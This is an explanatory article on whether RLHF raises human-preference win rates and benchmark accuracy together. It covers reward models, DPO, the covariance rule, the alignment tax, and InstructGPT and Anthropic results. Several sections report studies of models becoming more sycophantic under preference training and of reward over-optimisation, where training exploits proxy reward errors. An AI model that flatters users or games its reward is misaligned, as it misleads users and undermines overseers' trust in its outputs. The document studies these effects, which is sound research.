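# Does RLHF improve human preference and benchmark performance together? The evidence and the mechanisms

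## What RLHF changes and how its effects are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People first compare answers. Developers then train a second model to predict those choices and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the second model. Researchers developed the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text summaries. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

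Developers measure the effects of RLHF with preference evaluations and benchmarks. Preference evaluations measure how often human judges, or models used in their place, choose the new model's answers over another model's. Benchmarks measure how many questions with known answers the model gets right. A rise in one does not guarantee a rise in the other, because a model could win more comparisons by sounding better without answering more questions correctly, or improve on benchmarks in ways its users never notice.

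### The training sequence

Training starts from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 textbook usually called the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and fragments that resemble a web page's list of events. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the right name. Most people would choose the second, but whether a test credits both depends on how it extracts an answer.

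Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes most of that difference in manner. It continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with good answers, and normally only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the model learns the shape of an answer and where to end it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by hired labelers.

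To collect preference data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert points out that the chosen answer does not have to be correct, just better than the alternatives. A pair goes into training even if both answers are wrong. The labelers also agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

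A reward model turns these choices into a number. It starts as a copy of an SFT model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that outputs a single score, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the other, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

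where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the gap between the two scores stands for the log odds that a person will pick $y_w$, and the loss is large when the model gave good odds to the answer people rejected. This way of modelling choices is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Equal scores imply a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A lead of two points for the preferred answer implies 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while the same lead for the wrong answer costs 2.13.

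The formula has no term for truth, so correctness matters only to the extent that people prefer correct answers. The reward model also predicts those preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest, the models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores each one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others, in deliberately limited steps. The quantity it maximises is

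$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same probability under the frozen SFT model. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The second term as a whole is the KL penalty. If the trained model gives an answer ten times the probability it had under the SFT model, the logarithm is 2.3, so that answer loses $2.3\beta$ from its reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it move further to increase its reward, including reward that comes from the reward model's errors. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a third term that keeps the probability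 of ordinary pretraining text high, because RLHF without it had lowered scores on several public tests.

PPO is costly and awkward to run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out. For any reward $r$, the best solution to the KL-penalised problem has a known form,

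$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the pairwise loss becomes

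$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, each measured relative to its probability under the starting model. The answer pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate answers during training, as it does under PPO.

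### What newer pipelines add

Few recent models have gone through only those three steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep revising the preference data and reward models. The open model family Olmo 3 is unusually well documented because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and scores for each stage in *Olmo 3*. Their assistant models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the reference or running code against test cases. SFT for the everyday chat version used about 2.15 million prompts and started from a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning.

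Olmo 3's developers built its preference data without asking people to choose between answers. For many pairs, they took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the large model's answer is better. For others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Training on such data is preference tuning, a wider category that includes RLHF, but it is not RLHF in the strict sense. Cost is a large part of the motive, since human annotation scales badly, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains. However, an AI judge's biases may pass into the data. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, so it is hard to establish how common the practice is at the leading companies.

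The stage names also don't reliably show which kind of reward is used. Olmo 3's RLVR stage includes chat prompts whose responses another language model scores between 0 and 1, which is closer to a preference reward than to a checked answer. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from that stage as well, and report that this did not destabilise training.

Other developers have combined the training stages differently. The small model in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) went through SFT and 200 steps of RLVR, with no preference stage. The sequence in *Limite 1B* (2026) includes distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), one pass of DPO over roughly 18,000 pairs, reinforcement learning and two more rounds of SFT, with some weight averaging between stages. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) combines verifiable rewards and preference rewards in one reinforcement learning framework, with a penalty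 to discourage long answers.

A comparison between a base model and its released assistant therefore measures the combined effect of several treatments, and the name "instruct" does not specify which ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes SFT as the step that turns a base model into an instruct model, whereas Olmo 3 Instruct is the product of all three stages.

### Two yardsticks

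The RLHF Book contrasts two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The first is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The second covers much the same ground under headings, with a numbered list for tonight, a list of daily habits, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. There is no answer key, so a judge picks one of the two, and a model's win rate is the share of such comparisons that its answers win. The second answer contains some extra advice, so a judge who picks it may be responding to the advice, the layout or both, and the recorded vote doesn't show which.

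A win rate can be interpreted only if the opponent is known, and it also depends on the prompts and the judge. The largest InstructGPT model beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in 71% when the same GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used hired labelers to judge InstructGPT, while the public site Arena collects votes from visitors who compare two anonymous models. AlpacaEval 2, a common automatic evaluation, uses a language model (an LLM judge) to compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and its "LC" score statistically corrects for length.

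The other measure, benchmark accuracy, is the share of questions with an answer key that a model gets right. A simple question might be "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen, (D) helium." Evaluators have two main ways of determining the model's answer. One is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options as the next piece of text and count the most probable one as its answer. This is convenient for base models because the model doesn't have to write a reply. The other is to let the model write a reply and have a program search it for the letter. If the program accepts only letters, a correct reply that names carbon dioxide without giving a letter would score zero.

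Ettinger and colleagues scored the text their tuned models generated. They gave the models no worked examples, let them write up to 32,768 tokens, and removed the private reasoning before a program extracted the final answer. Scores vary from run to run because the models sample their words partly at random. The standard deviation across three runs averaged 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; and 1.2 points on AlpacaEval. Gains of about a point on GPQA or AlpacaEval are hard to tell from noise without repeat runs.

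### Three separate questions

Arguments about RLHF and benchmarks often mix questions that need different evidence. Whether preference and benchmark scores both rise for the same model is a descriptive question, and answering it requires a win rate and an accuracy score for the same two versions of that model. The answer can still depend on which versions are compared. During the RLVR stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 23.3% to 57.9%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. Yet both scores were higher in the final model than in the SFT version.

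Attributing a rise to RLHF rather than to SFT or another stage requires measurements before and after the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with the user more than doubled at the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through RLVR. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown the increase but not the stage at which it occurred.

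Knowing which training stage produced a gain may still not identify the cause, because each stage combines a type of reward with a type of prompt. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics problems did, but gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model. A benchmark gain after "RLHF" could therefore come less from the preferences than from the extra training in writing whole answers.

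The remaining question is the route from training to score, and several routes can operate at once.

- The content may improve, with more correct claims and sounder reasons, which could raise both measures.
- The style may change, so that answers grow longer, tidier or warmer while their claims stay the same, and the win rate rises alone.
- The model may adhere more closely to the expected answer format, ending on a letter or number that the scoring program can find, and so get marks for knowledge it already had.
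- Training may elicit reasoning, meaning that the model starts to write out intermediate steps which the base model could produce but seldom did unprompted.
- Probability may concentrate on answers the model already gave some of the time, so that a correct solution which used to appear in four samples out of ten appears in nine, although the model can solve nothing that was previously out of its reach.

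## When training on preferences should raise accuracy

Preference training should raise accuracy on a question if the reward model tends to score correct answers above wrong ones. This condition becomes exact under the KL-penalised objective, because the best solution has a simple form from which its effect on any property of the answers can be derived in a few lines.

### The best solution and the covariance rule

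Take a single prompt, write $r(y)$ for the reward of an answer $y$, and let $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The solution on which DPO rests is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. A short proof shows that it is the best one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\lambda(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z(\lambda)$. Putting that into the objective turns it into

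$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(\lambda) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only between identical distributions, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. A weaker KL penalty means a larger $\lambda$. The probabilities don't change at $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 1$ the ratio of an answer's probability to that of any answer scoring one point lower is multiplied by 2.7.

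Now let $c(y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that its average is the model's accuracy on this prompt. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[rc] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, c).$$

Accuracy on a prompt rises with optimisation pressure $\lambda$ exactly when the covariance between reward and correctness $c$ is positive across the answers the model currently gives to that prompt. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the same identity for any quantity in place of $c$. If that quantity is the reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance, so mean reward never falls as $\lambda$ grows, although accuracy can.

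Because $c$ takes only two values, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the mean reward of correct answers and the mean reward of wrong ones, where $p$ is the current accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this result to explain why models become more sycophantic. On a prompt that asserts something false, agreement is the wrong answer, and under weak pressure it becomes more common whenever agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections. If the starting model almost always corrects such claims, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and accuracy barely changes. In RLVR the reward is correctness itself, so the gap is always positive and the optimum can't lower accuracy on the training questions, but a learned preference reward doesn't guarantee this.

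The same rule applies to the win rate. Let $h(y)$ be the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to the opponent's answer. The win rate changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,h)$, averaged over prompts. For both win rate and accuracy to rise, the reward's covariances with $h$ and with $c$ must each be positive when averaged over prompts and over the path from zero to the final $\lambda$. A reward model that predicts people's choices better than chance will usually covary positively with $h$, at least at first. Whether it also covaries positively with $c$ depends on what people favor when they choose.

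Both covariances compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's correlation with correctness across different prompts can be misleading. Suppose a reward model gave three points to every answer to an easy question and one point to every answer to a hard one. Its scores would correlate strongly with correctness when pooled over many questions, but training on them would change nothing, because all the answers to any one question would score the same.

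### One reward, two starting models

Suppose the reward is 0.5 points for a correct answer plus 1.5 points for a long one. Two models each start with 40% accuracy and write long answers half the time. In the first model, length is unrelated to correctness. In the second, correct answers tend to be short and wrong ones long. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | First model, start | First model, end | Second model, start | Second model, end |
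|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 2.0 | 0.200 | 0.428 | 0.100 | 0.229 |
| Correct, short | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.096 | 0.300 | 0.153 |
| Wrong, long | 1.5 | 0.300 | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.556 |
| Wrong, short | 0.0 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy | | 40% | 52% | 40% | 38% |
| Mean reward | | 0.95 | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.37 |

The second model loses accuracy even though the reward never penalises correctness. Its wrong answers are longer than its correct ones, so they start with a higher mean reward (1.0 against 0.875). The covariance between reward and correctness is therefore 0.24 × (−0.125), or −0.03, compared with +0.12 for the first model. If a judge chose between answers with the Bradley-Terry odds that this reward implies, training would give the first model a win rate of about 61% against its starting version and the second about 59%, so a developer who looked only at win rates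 would think both had improved by similar amounts.

An initial rise or fall in accuracy can reverse as $\lambda$ increases. In the second model, accuracy falls to its minimum near $\lambda = 0.85$, returns to 40% at about 1.5 and reaches 54% at 3, because correct long answers have the highest reward and eventually displace the rest. Accuracy can also rise first and then fall. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few wrong answers with extremely high rewards can dominate at large $\lambda$, even if wrong answers score lower on average.

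### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it can give rare answers higher scores than they deserve, and training then pushes the language model towards those answers. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect with GPT-3-era models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

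They did this with PPO and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

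The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

In terms of the covariance rule, the proxy's covariance with the gold score is positive at first, zero when the gold score peaks, and negative afterwards. The simplest kind of random error doesn't explain that reversal. If gold scores were normally distributed and the proxy only added independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising by half as much as the proxy score. Noise with a different distribution, such as one with more extreme errors, could make the gold score fall, but Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that drift away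 from the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, and the proxy would then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

In these runs, the KL penalty did not prevent this. It acted like stopping early, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, which drop the separate reward model. The formula used for RL also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

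The amount of preference data limits how far a model can usefully move from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The paper tests the dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, both with best-of-$n$ and when the $e^{\lambda r}$ weights were applied directly to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. More data raises the ceiling slowly. By the simplified formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

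In all of these experiments, the "true" reward is a model's estimate of preference. They therefore measure how training on a proxy can diverge from the preferences behind it, but not the gap between preference and correctness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that labelers may pick answers that only appear to be what they want. A model could lose accuracy while staying well short of over-optimisation in their sense, as the second model in the worked example does.

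### Why the spread of rewards matters

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still raise accuracy slowly when used for training. The covariance between reward and correctness is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations, so accuracy changes little when the answers' rewards are close together. Dividing every reward in the worked example by ten preserves the ranking, but the first model then reaches 41% accuracy instead of 52%.

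In that case a developer could raise $\lambda$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the rewards have an ordinary scale overall but are nearly equal for all the answers the model is likely to write. The training gradient is then close to zero. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward over the model's answers, raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training.

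Their main experiment started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after SFT. An existing reward model served as the ground truth, and the researchers trained five others on its labels, using different mixtures of the starting model's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a version of the ground truth that kept every ranking but compressed the scores. On a common scale, the compressed version's rewards had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models. The trained models ranked only 59% to 66% of the starting model's answer pairs correctly, yet they raised the true reward faster than the compressed version did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of them also did better than the original ground truth.

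After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with ranking accuracy on the starting model's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately squeezed reward model, so it isn't evidence that good ranking does harm. An average of variance and ranking accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Ranking accuracy mattered more as training went on, because the runs on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could decline. In a second set of experiments, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

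Reward variance also depends on the language model being trained, so the best reward model for one initial language model can be a poor one for another. If benchmark accuracy stays flat after a short stage of preference training, it may therefore be because people's choices carry no information about correctness, or because the reward model scored the language model's typical answers too similarly for training to use the information those choices do carry.

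### The alignment tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, approaches losses of capability from inside the network. At any layer, the model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space, $v$, and a capability such as mathematics to another, $k$, both of length one. Training shifts the representation by some amount $\delta$, and the KL penalty limits the length of the shift to $B$. The gain in safety is the component of $\delta$ along $v$, written $\Delta_S$, and the change in capability is its component along $k$, written $\Delta_C$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

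$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

When $\alpha$ is a right angle, the model can use the whole budget $B$ to improve safety without losing capability. Otherwise, holding capability fixed leaves a safety gain of $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, where $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. Young calls $\tau$ the alignment tax rate.

The tax rate measures how closely the two goals are tied, but squaring $\cos\alpha$ removes its sign, which determines whether the tie helps or hurts. Suppose $B = 1$. If the angle is 60°, a shift along $v$ raises capability by 0.5, and if it is 120°, the same shift lowers capability by 0.5. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases, and holding capability fixed allows a safety gain of 0.87 in both. When the two directions coincide, the tax rate is one and the frontier equation gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together, although Young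 writes that a tax rate of one means any safety gain requires a loss of capability. (Young does derive a "negative tax" for capability changes that also point towards safety.) The sign of $\cos\alpha$ plays much the same role as the sign of the covariance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax more simply as the benchmark score before alignment minus the score after it, which keeps the sign.

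Young also predicts which taxes should shrink as models grow. Some directions overlap only because a network has to pack many features into a limited number of dimensions, and this overlap should shrink as that number increases. Other overlaps reflect the tasks themselves. Persuasion and manipulation, for instance, both require a model of the reader's beliefs, so scaling would not separate them. Measuring the tax on each task across a family of models would test this prediction, but Young leaves that to future work.

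In practice, a developer could measure the angles first and then train around them. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces a similar method, which removes the part of each safety update that would disturb general tasks. Young thinks its results (losses below 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding) match the theory, but grants that other models of the trade-off would fit them equally well. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* reports evidence against the starting assumption: the directions that amplify safe behaviour also amplify unsafe behaviour, and no subspace was found that selectively governs safety. Even if the assumption holds, the geometry describes only small shifts near the starting model.

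### What the covariance rule omits

Unlike the covariance rule, Young's picture includes the fact that prompts share a network. The rule assumes that the answers to one prompt can change without affecting the answers to others. In a real model, an update on a chat prompt changes weights that also produce the answers to benchmark questions, which seldom appear in the preference data.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a variant of DPO with an added SFT term, and compared it with the SFT version it started from. Most of the preferred answers were long pieces of analysis. Two of the three test tasks had no counterpart in the preference data. Accuracy barely changed on one of them, extracting three fields from a passage, going from 97.5% to 97.0%. Accuracy on the other, sorting a query into one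 of five categories, fell from 93.8% to an average of 63.6% over eight runs. In most of the failures the model chose the wrong category from the five, and in some it made up a category name.

The covariance between reward and correctness on the training prompts could not have predicted that difference. Yuan suggests that the sorting task's short labels conflicted most with the long answers that training favoured, but three tasks are too few to establish this. The preferences were synthetic and the model was small, so the loss may be larger or smaller in other settings.

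Real training also stops short of the optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates it only near convergence and in a sufficiently flexible model, and Razin and colleagues say that runs commonly last only a few epochs. This affects rare answers most, because the formula multiplies the probability of every answer, even one the model would write once in a million attempts, whereas a training run can directly reinforce only the answers it samples. In one of Razin and colleagues' theorems, the guaranteed training time grows in inverse proportion to the starting probability of a good answer. A question the starting model gets right once in a thousand tries may therefore show no gain after a short run, even when the reward clearly favours the correct answer.

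## Models compared before and after RLHF

Developers can test the same model before and after RLHF, so their reports can show whether preference and accuracy rise together. OpenAI and Anthropic published such comparisons in 2022 and 2023, for models that are now obsolete. The results seem to conflict. InstructGPT scored lower on several benchmarks after RLHF, Anthropic's larger models scored higher, and GPT-4's average barely changed. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which "before" model each team chose and how it posed the questions.

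### InstructGPT's gains and losses

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had tried to make the second version a strong opponent. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and the team kept the text that earned the highest reward-model score. Labelers also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

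All of these figures are relative to the base model, so they include the effect of SFT. InstructGPT's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model was 73.4%.

The benchmark scores of the 175-billion-parameter models were less uniform. The table gives zero-shot results, so the prompts contained no worked examples. The exception is TruthfulQA, whose prompt always contained six sample questions with answers.

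| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, judging whether a passage supports a conclusion (accuracy, %) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
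| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite misconceptions (true and informative, %) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

After PPO alone, the model scored below GPT-3 on four of the six tests. On DROP, however, most of the loss was already present after SFT when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, while the PPO model scored only 27.8. SFT had apparently changed how the model responded to questions without examples, and adding examples corrected this but did not undo the loss that appeared under PPO.

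The scoring rule may account for part of the drop in scores. The evaluators cut off each reply at the first line break and scored SQuAD and DROP by F1, which measures how closely the reply's words match those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes a nine-word sentence that includes it. The answer is right, but only a third of the reply's words match, so F1 drops from 1 to 0.5. BLEU similarly rewards words that match a reference translation. The published scores therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from wordier replies and how much from worse reading. HellaSwag avoids this problem because the evaluators compared the probabilities of fixed options, and PPO lowered that score by 3.8 points.

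The largest change in the table is a gain on TruthfulQA, where the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 27.1% for the SFT model to 75.2% after PPO. GPT-3 and the SFT model had seen the same six examples, so unfamiliarity with the answer format probably doesn't explain the gap. The labelers were told to consider truthfulness, and their choices on this test probably did favour correct answers, in which case the covariance rule predicts a rise. The PPO model was more cautious when the prompt also told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Its answers were then true 94.4% of the time, but both true and informative only 58.8% of the time.

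Even the difference between the SFT and PPO columns reflects more than RLHF, because the PPO runs started from a different version of the SFT model. The version in the table was trained for 16 epochs on the demonstrations, while the one used to start PPO was trained on them for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses with the extra pretraining term in their objective, using eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data for every answer the model generated. The resulting version, usually called InstructGPT, is in the last column of the table. HellaSwag rose above GPT-3's score, and SQuAD and translation recovered most of what they had lost under PPO. With worked examples in the prompt, SQuAD returned to GPT-3's level (69.9 against 69.8), while DROP and translation stayed two to three points behind. Labelers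 liked the resulting models about as much as those trained with PPO alone. The main drawback was that the extra text doubled the training time.

Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding pretraining text. When the team raised $\beta$ to 2.0 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the reward fell sharply, yet scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the model handles a benchmark passage. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of writing and protects the shared weights more broadly.

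Including pretraining text also became less effective with further training. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as many episodes, still including that text, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. A single before-and-after comparison therefore depends partly on when the developer stopped training.

Human evaluators much preferred the final InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it was still somewhat worse at DROP and translation. They also preferred it to the SFT model, and it scored higher than that model on HellaSwag, RTE, SQuAD and TruthfulQA but lower on DROP and translation. Whether RLHF lowered benchmark performance (an "alignment tax") depends a good deal on which of these two models is the baseline.

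### Training on benchmark tasks instead

The same team also tried the opposite approach, fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0. Both collections turn public language tests into written instructions. If people wanted an assistant to perform better on such tasks, labelers should have rated these models highly.

The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but worse than the SFT model. Against that SFT baseline, FLAN won 29.8% of comparisons and T0 won 26.8%. InstructGPT beat FLAN 78% of the time and T0 79% of the time, even though Ouyang and colleagues gave both some help by using the reward model to choose their best checkpoints.

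"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" found that training on a million examples of benchmark-like tasks, as in the FLAN and T0 models, earned less approval than training on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations closer to customers' own requests. The paper attributes this to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public benchmarks contain more of the former because a program can easily score a label or a short answer. The paper does not give benchmark scores for the FLAN and T0 models, so it does not show the other half of the expected trade-off, that these models do better on benchmarks.

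### Anthropic's small and large models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF lowered benchmark performance only in small models. They trained Anthropic models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The starting models had gone through context distillation rather than SFT on human demonstrations. Context distillation trains a model to behave as though a fixed description of a helpful assistant preceded every conversation. Crowdworkers then talked with the models and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could discourage it.

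Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final 52-billion-parameter model to the context-distilled one. They also chose its replies over those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from that figure.

The team averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA, and compared the RLHF models with plain language models. RLHF lowered the zero-shot average of the small models and raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. When the prompt included worked examples, the two larger models did about as well with RLHF as without it. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which RLHF did not help them.

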